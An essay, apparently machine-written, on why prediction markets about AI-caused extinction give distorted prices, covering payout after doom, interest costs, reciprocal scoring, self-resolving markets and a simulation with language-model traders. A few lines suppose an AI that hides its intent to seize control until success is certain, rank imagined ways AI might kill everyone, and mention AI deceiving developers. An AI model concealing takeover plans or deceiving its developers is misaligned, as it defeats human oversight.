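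A market on a good outcome will tend to show too low a probability if traders mostly fear disappointment, and too high a probability if they mostly fear death. Manifold's market on "doom if AGI by 2040" refunds everyone if AGI does not arrive in time, so its λ compares doom with a future in which AGI went well. Money might matter little in either case, and some kinds of doom leave people alive and possibly still trading. Nobody can say with confidence whether that λ is 0.01 or 1.

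Yudkowsky's market on the reasons for an okay outcome mostly avoids this problem, since every answer can win only if things turn out well. But mana would still be worth more under some answers than others. Manifold would not survive the collapse of civilization in answer L, so even a trader who thought L very plausible would have no reason to buy it. Its 2% probability is therefore weak evidence of how plausible traders find it.

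### Why the extinction markets are not at zero

If traders cared only about the final payout, a market on human extinction would trade at 0%. Dillard's market trades at 14%, so its traders must have other reasons to hold YES.

One reason to buy such shares is that a trader can profit without surviving until the market resolves, by reselling them at a higher price. Suppose a share costs 14 cents, and a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that alarming news will raise the price to 30 cents within a year, and that otherwise it will drift down to 10. The share will then be worth 16 cents on average, so she should buy it. Whoever buys it from her at 30 cents must also resell it to profit, because the final holder gets nothing.

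Users also lose little when they lose mana, which is play money, so a worried user can buy YES just to put her concern on record, warn others or annoy optimists. She gets those rewards on the day she bets, while a skeptic who wants to push the price down has to buy NO at 86 cents and wait until 2100 to gain only 14 cents.

These motives make the price reflect what people with mana think and feel like expressing, so it tracks the probability of extinction less closely than it would if bettors could collect a payout.

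### Polls weighted by mana

Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, lists about a dozen Manifold markets on AI catastrophe and related events, and admits that many have little liquidity. A reader replied that many such markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls" because their traders can't benefit from a YES resolution. The reader found this interesting but advised care in interpreting the results.

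In Dillard's market, traders who bet NO can collect if they are right. But in Kendiukhov's most active market, "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", nobody can ever win anything, because every answer depends on everyone being dead. Its traders ranked a gradual takeover of resources above an engineered pandemic. That ranking reflects what a self-selected group finds plausible, and the sizes of their bets depend on how much mana they have and how much they enjoy the topic.

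A poll can still be informative. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* describes an experiment in which people traded on geopolitical events and had to state a probability from 0 to 100 before each trade. Combining these stated beliefs using previously validated methods produced forecasts at least as accurate as the market prices. Using the stated beliefs and the prices together was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. This is some evidence that people's stated probabilities can be useful without a market price. However, the participants knew that events would soon show who was right, and the researchers could see each person's answer. On Manifold, a reader sees one price, in which a user with Ṁ100,000 may outweigh hundreds of others.

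Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels. If λ stays the same, it cancels out when a reader compares the odds at two dates. A rise from 14% to 20% multiplies the market odds by about 1.5, so traders' private odds have also risen by about half, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. λ also cancels out between two extinction markets with similar traders, so the ratio of their odds may be informative even if neither figure is. A single rich trader can distort either comparison.

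### How the threat of doom distorts other prices

Markets that never mention extinction can have the same fault. Suppose money is worthless after doom and equally valuable in every other future. Futures that end in doom then drop out of every trader's calculation, and what she will pay is

P(event and no doom) ÷ P(no doom),

which is the probability of the event *given survival*.

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of killing everyone. She also thinks nothing else will kill everyone. If a contract pays $1 for AGI's arrival, but only after the danger has struck or passed, she will pay up to 47 cents for it. That is the chance that AGI arrives and she survives (0.36) divided by the chance that she survives (0.76). Reading the price as her forecast would therefore understate how likely she thinks AGI is. The problem is smaller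 if the market pays on the day a company announces AGI, because she would probably have time to spend the money.

Prices for protective policies err in the opposite direction. One market on Kendiukhov's list is about whether there will be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033. A trader might give a moratorium a 10% chance, and put the risk of doom at 10% with one and 40% without. Because she can collect only if doom is avoided, she will pay 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or 14 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if there is a moratorium.

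A pessimist about AI could bet on her beliefs by buying YES on moratoriums and treaties, since these bets pay out in the futures where she expects to be alive to spend the money. She can trade with anyone who has a view on the policy, whether or not they have one about AI. But her purchases raise the price above the policy's probability, so the price becomes a worse estimate of whether the policy will pass and still doesn't clearly show how likely a catastrophe is. Money also might not be worth more to her if the policy passed. If she wants it for preventing a catastrophe, she may need it most when a treaty has narrowly failed and least when an excellent one is in force.

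### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed on a bet that avoids the collection problem by paying the pessimist in advance. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless non-aligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI they control. If either man dies in the meantime, his heirs take over his side.

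The odds look like even money, because Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if 100 is more than 200(1 − *q*), or *q* is above 50%. But he has the use of the $100 for thirteen years. If he can earn a real interest rate of *r* on it, he breaks even when

100(1 + r)¹³ = 200(1 − q).

At a real interest rate of 2%, the break-even probability of doom by 2030 is 35%. At 4% it is 17%, and at 5.5% it is zero, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan therefore called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Commenting on his post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either.

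We can therefore infer little about either man's beliefs from the terms. If both could earn 2% a year on their money, Caplan would accept if he put the probability of catastrophe below 35%, and Yudkowsky would accept if he put it higher. Someone in Yudkowsky's position who badly needed cash might accept without fearing AI at all. Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival.

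A commenter on the same post described an earlier bet that isolates the danger better. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if somebody creates a non-aligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to profit only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. An estimate that low could still reflect a belief that such an AI would kill everyone or a belief that nobody will ever build one.

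Payment in advance works between two people who trust each other, but it would be hard for an exchange to copy. The optimist has to wait years for a debt that the pessimist expects never to repay. If Caplan had seen a 20% chance of default, his expected return would have fallen from 5.5% a year to 3.7%. The usual remedy is for the borrower to deposit what he might owe, but a pessimist who receives $100 and deposits $200 has less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. Letting him repay out of later earnings would free his money but bring back the risk of default.

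### Working upward from smaller disasters

People can collect on a disaster that kills a million people, so a forecaster could fit a power-law curve to markets on smaller death tolls and extend it to extinction. On that curve, the chance of an AI disaster with at least *N* deaths is

P(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ,

where *C* sets the overall level of risk and *a* sets how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Two prices are enough to find both.

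Suppose traders assign a 20% chance to a death toll of at least 10,000 and an 8% chance to a toll of at least a million. Each hundredfold increase in deaths then divides the probability by 2.5, and extending that trend to eight billion deaths gives a 1.3% chance of extinction. If the second market stood at 6% instead of 8%, the estimate would be 0.6%, so a two-point error in a thinly traded market would more than halve it.

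The line may also be the wrong shape. An AI that meant to seize control might avoid causing any harm until it was sure to succeed, in which case small accidents would be evidence about faulty software but not about takeover. A disaster with a million deaths might frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. The last survivors would also be more scattered and harder to kill than the first billion victims, so extinction could be less likely than the line implies.

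Markets on smaller disasters only partly avoid the payment problem. Suppose traders put the chance of at least a million deaths at 8%, including a 3% chance of sudden extinction with no smaller disaster first. YES holders can collect only in the other 5%, and the chance of survival is 97%, so the price is 5 ÷ 97, or about 5%. The price therefore leaves out the risk of sudden extinction, which is what a reader wanted to learn about. On the other hand, people might be poorer after a survivable disaster and value each dollar more, which would push the price above the probability. These markets are useful in their own right, but they give a poor estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

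### Asking the survivors

Isaac King's Manifold market resolves according to a poll of experts in 2100, so it pays both sides in the same futures. A trader who buys at 38% profits if the experts say the right figure for 2023 was higher. Traders on either side must be alive to collect, so λ is 1.

A commenter on the market objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, since anyone taking the poll will know that humanity survived. Another replied that people have managed to judge the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without being badly misled by its peaceful end. That precedent is encouraging, but even experts with no hindsight bias could give an answer that is too low.

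Imagine that the evidence in 2023 leaves two possibilities equally likely. Either AI is very dangerous, with a 60% chance of catastrophe, or it is fairly safe, with a 2% chance. The right overall figure is 31%. By 2100, experts have found out which was true. Survivors are more likely to be living in the safe case, by 0.49 to 0.20, or 71% to 29%. The answer that traders should expect from them is

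(0.29 × 60%) + (0.71 × 2%) = 19%.

The experts could avoid this by considering only what people knew in 2023, as the question's wording suggests. It is doubtful that they would manage to, and traders have to guess whether they will. If traders allow for the effect, their 38% understates how worried they are, but they had staked only Ṁ388 altogether, so the figure is weak evidence.

Organizers could settle a long-term market sooner by asking experts instead of waiting for the outcome. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) reports that Graefe and Weinhardt resolved long-term markets using the outcomes of separate markets open only to experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this works only if the organizers already know who the experts are, and that finding this out is one of the main reasons to hold a market. The objection is especially strong for human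 extinction caused by AI, because nobody has a record of being right about it.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organizers who cannot wait for a question to resolve can pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person forecasts the other team's median answer and earns more the closer the forecast is. The exercise can end in two weeks, so everyone is paid before any catastrophe.

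The hope is that forecasters will find the truth the easiest answer to agree on. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a *Schelling point*, an answer on which people converge without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But forecasters could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if all three agree. They could all research the question and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any research. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort answers fail only if at least one forecaster is certain to research the question carefully, the others know that someone will, and everyone expects careful research to lead to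 the same answer.

Their mathematical model makes the last assumption easier to examine. A forecaster cares a certain amount, α, about being close to the truth, and a certain amount, π, about the prize for being close to the others. Her best entry is the weighted average

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) ÷ (α + π).

In the model, each person's own evidence is also her best guide to what the others will enter, so her estimate of the probability equals her estimate of their answers, and she reports what she believes. On AI risk, these two estimates can differ widely. Someone who puts extinction at 30%, expects the other team to average 2%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth should enter 7.6%. Reciprocal scoring would therefore suppress the disagreement that readers of extinction forecasts need to see.

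Karger and colleagues recognize this danger, and argue that forecasters won't expect bias from peers with excellent records. They also discuss private information. If a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each of fifty opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, she has good reason to use it, because there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. They suggest awarding prizes for the best written reasoning to discourage laziness, and keeping team membership anonymous to discourage collusion.

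Their first test took place in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for accuracy prizes. A second, the reciprocal group, competed to match a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier forecasting tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardized error on which lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable on this measure, but the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

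This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a respected panel's forecasts as to predict what actually happens. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the experts on this panel were forecasting events whose outcomes everybody would know within weeks.

The second test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. However, their combined median forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths were too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that their reported forecasts had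 sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk, because ordinary tournaments give feedback too slowly on such questions. The method probably motivates people to put in effort, but neither test could show whether the teams would converge on the danger of AI or merely on what they think forecasters say about it.

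### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a similar idea into a market. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, enters her own probability, and does not return.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. When it ends, the last trader's forecast stands in for the truth.
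4. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee. Every earlier trader receives a score that depends on whether she moved the forecast toward the final one.

If *r* is the final probability, a trader who moves the forecast from *q₀* to *q₁* scores

r ln(q₁ ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)].

A trader who raises the market probability from 20% to 30% gains 0.08 if the market ends at 40% and loses 0.08 if it ends at 10%. The last trader is a reasonable judge because she has seen everyone else's forecast and has some information of her own.

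The flat fee is meant to prevent manipulation. Without it, a trader near the end could mislead the last trader and then collect for agreeing with her. The earlier trader would have reason to exaggerate, since two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree exactly. If at least *k* more people bring independent information after a trader, their evidence outweighs her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between a trader's own belief and what she expects the last trader to say. If each trader has a clue that points to the right answer 90% of the time, their formula keeps the gap below one percentage point when *k* is 11. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, *k* has to be 149. Clues about whether AI will cause extinction are presumably of the weaker kind.

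Honest forecasting is an equilibrium under five assumptions, meaning that no trader can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The traders must be perfectly rational and indifferent to risk. They must have the same prior beliefs and know that they do. Different clues must lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew. The clues must be independent of one another given the true answer. Every clue must be at least slightly informative, but none can be overwhelming. Other equilibria exist, such as everyone repeating the first forecast, but that one pays nothing because nobody has moved the forecast.

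Srinivasan and colleagues call for an experiment but did not run one. Others have tested simpler markets that pay according to the closing price. The obvious fear is that these markets become what Manifold's *Self-resolving* page calls a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's description of investors guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that traders will take the question at face value because it is the only thing that stands out to all of them. They found similar trading in such markets and ordinary ones, but their comparison had only six participants.

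*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which the two kinds of market were almost equally accurate. Participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that very few participants passed a comprehension check, so the group may not have understood that the two markets paid differently. The review also describes a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, in which three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. On yes/no questions, none of the three did better than guessing.

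More encouraging evidence comes from a related method called peer betting, in which people bet on one another's answers. In an experiment described in the same review, participants tried to identify which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen, and could draw extra marbles from the chosen box by doing an unpaid task. Those who bet on the true answer did the most extra work, those who bet on their peers' answers did less, and those with no incentive did the least. Participants who did more work were also more accurate. Paying people for agreement can therefore get them to look for evidence, at least when evidence about the true answer is available.

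Questions about AI doom fit the theory badly. Traders who disagree about extinction often have the same evidence but different priors, which violates the second assumption. Their clues are not independent either, since many have read the same essays. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) leaves open how far apart traders' priors can be before honesty stops being profitable. It also notes how powerful the last trader is. If one trader in ten wants to push the figure up regardless of the evidence, there is about a 10% chance that the market will end with such a trader and pay everyone else based on that trader's figure.

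*Evidence Markets* (2026) instead proposes resolving the market on evidence submitted by the crowd. Traders can submit evidence that helps distinguish between the possible answers, with or without placing a bet. This might suit a question on which new experiments keep appearing, such as whether AI systems deceive their developers. But a market on extinction can pay its winners only if it settles before the event, using the evidence available by then. If there are no warning signs, the last trader will know little more than the first.

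## What distant resolution dates do to prices

Someone who is certain that humanity will survive AI can expect to win with a NO share in Dillard's market, but she has to wait until 2100 for the money. Suppose the market used dollars instead of mana. With YES at 14%, she pays 86 cents now and receives a dollar about 73 years later. Her annual return *r* has to satisfy

0.86 × (1 + r)⁷³ = 1,

which gives about 0.2% a year. If she put the 86 cents into an account that paid 4%, she would have about $15 by 2100. At that rate, a dollar due in 73 years is worth about 6 cents today, so 6 cents is the most she should pay for a NO share, however sure she is that it will win. YES would have to rise above 94% before betting against it paid better than a savings account.

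The return she gives up by tying her money to the bet is its *opportunity cost*. In this market, it is so large that nobody has a financial incentive to correct the price. If 14% is far too high, skeptics would earn only 0.2% a year by betting against it. If it is far too low, believers would still be paying 14 cents for a future dollar worth 6 cents today, even if they could collect after a catastrophe.

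Manifold users can't move their mana to a bank, so the usual alternative to a bet is another bet. Someone who bets well can therefore give up more than a bank's interest rate while waiting for a distant market to resolve.

### Unequal stakes and the no-trade zone

A distant resolution date pulls prices toward 50% because it deters buyers of the more expensive side more. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributes this difference to the larger sum those buyers tie up. At a price of 20 cents, a YES buyer puts up 20 cents and a NO buyer puts up 80. Suppose one trader thinks the chance is 22% and another thinks it is 18%. The first expects to make 2 cents on 20, a return of 10%, while the second expects to make 2 cents on 80, or 2.5%. If the market has two years to run and a safe investment would earn 8% in that time, the first trader buys and the second stays out, so the price rises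 above the average belief. When the price is over 50 cents, YES ties up more money, so the price falls below the average belief.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders stay away. They started from Manski's risk-neutral traders and added a preference for money now over money later. Write β for the amount that a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the resolution date. A trader with belief *q* buys YES at price *p* only if *q* is above *pβ*, and buys NO only if 1 − *q* is above (1 − *p*)β. Anyone whose belief lies between the two limits,

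1 − (1 − p)β < q < pβ,

does not trade. The table applies this to a price of 14 cents, with interest at 4% and both sides able to collect.

| Years to resolution | Buys NO if she puts the chance below | Buys YES if she puts the chance above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| 10 | Nobody buys | 21% |
| 25 | Nobody buys | 37% |
| 50 | Nobody buys | 99.5% |
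| 73 | Nobody buys | Nobody buys |

When a distant event has a low price, few people have a financial reason to push it lower. With four years to go, even a trader who is certain of NO earns more from interest than from buying NO, while a firm believer will still buy YES decades before the deadline.

Changing the price in the last row would not bring the traders back. A YES share and a NO share together cost a dollar. Even to a buyer certain of winning, a share is worth only 1/β today, so once β exceeds 2, the two shares are worth less than a dollar combined. At 4%, money doubles (β = 2) in just under 18 years, so by this reasoning a market that closes in 2100 should have no trades before about 2082. Dillard's already has 814 traders, so even those who buy NO must have some reason other than the final payout.

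Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, so this distortion doesn't apply to their 2% forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100. That may be another reason Manifold's figure is higher, besides the Metaculus figure being a median and Manifold's being closer to a mean.

### Prices and outcomes on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets, with over 500,000 transactions, from Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, ran for 205 days on average, and covered sports, politics and other subjects.

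In Page and Clemen's data, events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time, so both prices were too close to 50%. The gaps were wider in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Transactions made more than 100 days before expiry showed a stronger bias than later ones, and heavier trading did not significantly reduce the bias. Their theory predicts that the bias grows with the time remaining. Delay is probably not the whole cause, though, because short-dated markets can have a similar fault, the favourite-longshot bias.

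A trader who bought every contract priced above 50 cents and sold every contract priced below it would have earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the study's data. A trader who discounted future winnings at 25% a year would have gained nothing. Keen gamblers may well discount that steeply, since they can't place new bets with money tied up in a one-year contract.

The theory failed for prices near 0 and 1. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should bet against an event priced below 5 cents with a year or more to run. People on Intrade did so anyway, and the most extreme prices were about right. Page and Clemen suggest that the people still trading at those prices enjoy gambling or want to use the price to send a message to others. Many prices on AI questions are also low, so it is mildly reassuring that such traders once produced accurate ones. But the longest market in the data lasted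 649 days, and everyone in it could expect to find out who was right.

### A 4% chance that Jesus returns

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at around 96 cents. A trader who put $1,000 into NO stood to make about 4.2% but had to lock up her money for most of the year, and she could have earned roughly as much without betting. Traders could therefore all have been sure that he would not return, even though the price seemed to imply a 4% chance that he would.

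Gebele and Matthes treat the price of a near-certain share as its probability multiplied by a discount factor for waiting. To estimate the discount, they looked for Polymarket markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never fell sharply afterwards. They assumed that traders saw the highest-priced of these shares, at each distance from settlement, as practically certain to pay out, so any shortfall from a dollar was due to the wait. The average discount was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they chose the highest prices.

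Polymarket's near-certain shares were more underpriced the longer they had to run, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. The true figure may be lower, because some of those top prices must still have reflected a little doubt about the outcome, which the method counts as part of the discount.

The correction is easy to apply to a contract that ends soon. In June, YES on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 was at 12%, so NO was at 88 cents with about half a year left. At 4% a year, an 88-cent price corresponds to a belief of about 90% in NO, which lowers the probability of YES from 12% to about 10%. The displayed figure could fall by those two points by December even if nobody's beliefs change.

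The same correction fails in Dillard's market. Multiplying the 86-cent price of NO by 17.5, the number of dollars that $1 would grow to with interest, gives a probability of 1,500%. Gebele and Matthes cap such results at 100%, but the cap would apply at any YES price up to 94 cents, so adjusting the price for interest can't recover the traders' beliefs.

### A simulation with language-model traders

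The harm done by delay is hard to measure in real markets, because traders also tend to know less about distant events. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, avoided this problem by simulating the traders. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. He gave each trader $10,000 and told half to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one.

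The event in each market had a true probability of 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each of them privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They then traded for ten rounds, and put whatever cash they had left into a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one expected to earn 10%. Maresca varied whether the event would resolve in four days or in two years, and whether the traders earned interest on their contracts. He ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

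| Treatment | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. Antweiler's model, which Maresca extended to fit his experiment, predicted a bias of about 6 points, roughly ten times the effect he found. The effect is small enough to depend on which price is used. When the midpoint between bid and ask was used instead of the last trade price, the increase in the final round was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

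The effect on participation was much larger. Traders facing a two-year wait kept 17% of their wealth in contracts, compared with 62% when they earned interest. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the damage to accuracy, and that interest helps mainly by keeping people in the market, which should also make prices harder to manipulate.

Human traders may not have kept the price so accurate. When the true chance was 5%, YES had to cost about 12 cents before a NO buyer could expect to match the guaranteed 8% from the safe asset. Final prices were typically within three points of the truth, so some of the simulated traders must have been buying NO for a lower expected return than the safe asset offered, unless they hoped to sell at a profit before trading ended. People do this too, as Intrade's extreme prices show, but nobody knows whether they do it to the same extent.

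The result is harder to extend to 2100. Over two years the safe asset gains 8%, and traders who disagree strongly enough can still find a price that suits both of them. No such price exists over 73 years, when the asset gains about 1,650%. The simulation is good evidence that a price can survive a moderate opportunity cost if a few willing traders remain. It provides little evidence about a market in which nobody has a financial reason to trade, and Maresca notes that the problem may be worst for events several decades away. His traders also saw 200 draws from the probability they were estimating, and nobody has comparable evidence about the probability that AI wipes out humanity.

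### Paying people to wait

Antweiler proposes that the market's operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that suit each trader's attitude to risk, so that nobody would lose the growth of their savings by betting. Long Bets, a site for public long-term wagers whose winnings go to charity, does something similar, investing the stakes in a fund while the bet runs. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports that the site keeps half of the growth. Warren Buffett did not let the site hold the money for his own wager there. Instead, he had $640,000 invested in a US Treasury bond in 2008, and by 2012 it was worth $1 million.

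The two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, pay interest instead. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions in October 2024. The rate was 3.25% in February 2026, according to Maresca. Kalshi's help page lists a variable rate of 3.50% for customers with an average monthly balance of at least $250. Polymarket has paid 4% a year since September 2025, but only on selected long-dated markets. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain shares trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is consistent with interest reducing the discount, though the exchanges differ in many other ways.

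Interest at 4% would raise the return on an 86-cent NO share from 0.2% a year to about 4.2%. That is enough for someone who would otherwise use a savings account, but not for someone who would otherwise own stocks, since $100 grows to $259 in ten years at 10% and to only $148 at 4%. That investor would also have to trust the exchange and its variable interest rate to last until 2100.

The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid for it. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, so she earns interest on $250 although she paid $500. A trader who is right when most others are wrong may earn this reduced interest for years, even though her money would do the most to make the price accurate.

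Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000, and its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suspect that skilled traders had better uses for their money. If a trader expects to make 2% on each bet, five bets in a row should earn her more than 10%, and she can't make those bets with money locked into a contract for years.

A trader can collect Polymarket's 4% reward without having any opinion on the question by holding both YES and NO in the same market. Gebele and Matthes warn that this nearly riskless income could lead traders to demand higher returns from markets that don't pay the reward, which would push prices in those markets further from the probabilities. They have not clearly observed this effect.

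In some multiple-answer markets, Polymarket lets traders recover part of their stake early. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will get two dollars if C wins and one dollar otherwise. Polymarket lets her exchange the pair for a dollar in cash and a YES share in C, so only the uncertain part of her money stays tied up until the market resolves. Shares that are nearly certain to pay out trade closer to a dollar in these markets than in yes/no markets, especially when there are many answers. Traders in a yes/no market can't recover money this way, because a single NO share has no guaranteed payout.

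Neither exchange lists the questions about extinction, so none of this helps with them. Manifold has lent users back some of the mana tied up in their bets, which they repay when they sell or when the market resolves. The terms have changed over the years, and one version lent 2% a day without interest. If each day's loan is 2% of what is still tied up, a user has half of her stake back in five weeks.

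Loans let traders use their mana while they wait for a market to resolve, but they hardly raise the profit from a correct bet. Suppose Manifold eventually lends a NO buyer in Dillard's market her whole stake of Ṁ86. She can bet it elsewhere, and in 2100 she collects Ṁ100, repays Ṁ86 and keeps Ṁ14. Discounted at 4% a year, that profit is worth less than Ṁ1 today. Someone who buys YES as a warning can also borrow back her stake, and if she is right about AI, she will never have to repay it. Loans therefore lower the cost of buying shares to make a statement as well as the cost of correcting the price.

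### Betting on next year's price

Few people who trade in a market that closes in 2100 can expect to hold their shares until then. A 25-year-old would be 98. She can sell earlier, but then she has to forecast the price at that time instead of the final outcome. If she buys NO at 86 cents and wants to earn 4% in a year, she has to sell it for 89.4 cents next October, which requires YES to fall from 14% to 10.6%.

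A wrong price can last a long time under these conditions. Suppose every trader privately thinks the chance is 2% but expects the price to be 14% a year from now because it has been there for years. None of them can make money by buying NO, so the price stays at 14%, which confirms what they expected. Resolution would soon correct the price in a market that closes next month, but this market resolves in 73 years.

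Resale can also produce a sudden jump. Imagine that a laboratory reports an alarming incident, and that no trader thinks extinction is any more likely than before. They do think that the news will frighten other people. They see a 40% chance that the price will reach 30% within a year, and a 60% chance that it will still be 14%. A YES share will then be worth

(0.40 × 30) + (0.60 × 14) = 20.4 cents

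on average next year. Someone who wants a 4% return will pay up to 19.6 cents for it now. The page would go from 14% to nearly 20% on the day of the news, and a journalist could report that the incident had raised the risk of extinction by two fifths, although not one trader believed it.

The opposite mistake is just as possible, because the price can stay still when an informed trader has become much more worried. She may read the same report and decide that the danger has doubled, but if she expects everyone else to have forgotten the report by next year, she has no reason to buy.

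A week makes almost no difference to a 73-year wait, so the passage of time can't explain a sudden price move. Either traders have changed their beliefs or their guesses about one another, or someone has placed a large bet. Waiting helps to distinguish these explanations. If a jump disappears within a few weeks, with no news to reverse the first report, it probably didn't reflect a considered change of mind about the year 2100.

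Contracts with earlier deadlines offer another check, since their traders will soon be paid according to what happens. If news means that powerful AI will arrive sooner, prices for AGI announcements before 2027 or 2028 should rise along with the price of extinction by 2100. If only the distant market moves, resale is a more likely explanation. The check is imperfect because some news affects how dangerous AI is likely to be but not when it will arrive. For example, a discovery that a standard safety-training method doesn't work could justify a higher price for extinction without changing the price of any 2027 contract.

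## Thin trading and the reliability of low prices

The size of the bet needed to make a long-dated market jump varies widely. Ṁ10 is enough to double a price in at least one Manifold market on AI, but would not change the displayed price in others. Where an automated market maker sets the price, a formula gives the exact cost of moving it.

### What it costs to move a price

The best-known formula comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone replace the market's current forecast with her own. She collects a logarithmic score for the new forecast, much as on Metaculus, but has to pay out the score of the forecast she replaced. If she raises the probability from *p₀* to *p₁* and the event happens, she gains

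b ln(p₁ ÷ p₀).

If it does not happen, she loses

b ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)].

The market's sponsor sets the liquidity by choosing *b*. The trader has to deposit the most she could lose, so the second expression is the cost of moving the price.

Treating the trade as a purchase of YES shares gives the same answer. Under Hanson's rule, moving the price *p* by a tiny amount d*p* takes *b* d*p* ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] shares. Each costs *p*, so the step costs *b* d*p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and adding up the steps from *p₀* to *p₁* gives the logarithm above. With *b* at 1,000, going from 14% to 30% costs

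1,000 × ln(0.86 ÷ 0.70) = 206.

For that money, the trader gets about 968 YES shares at an average price of 21 cents.

Manifold's basic rule keeps the product of the two kinds of share in its pool constant. With *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares,

y × n = k, and the price of YES is n ÷ (y + n).

A YES buyer who pays *x* adds *x* NO shares to the pool and takes none out, so her cost is the increase in *n*:

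x = √k × [√(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − √(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))].

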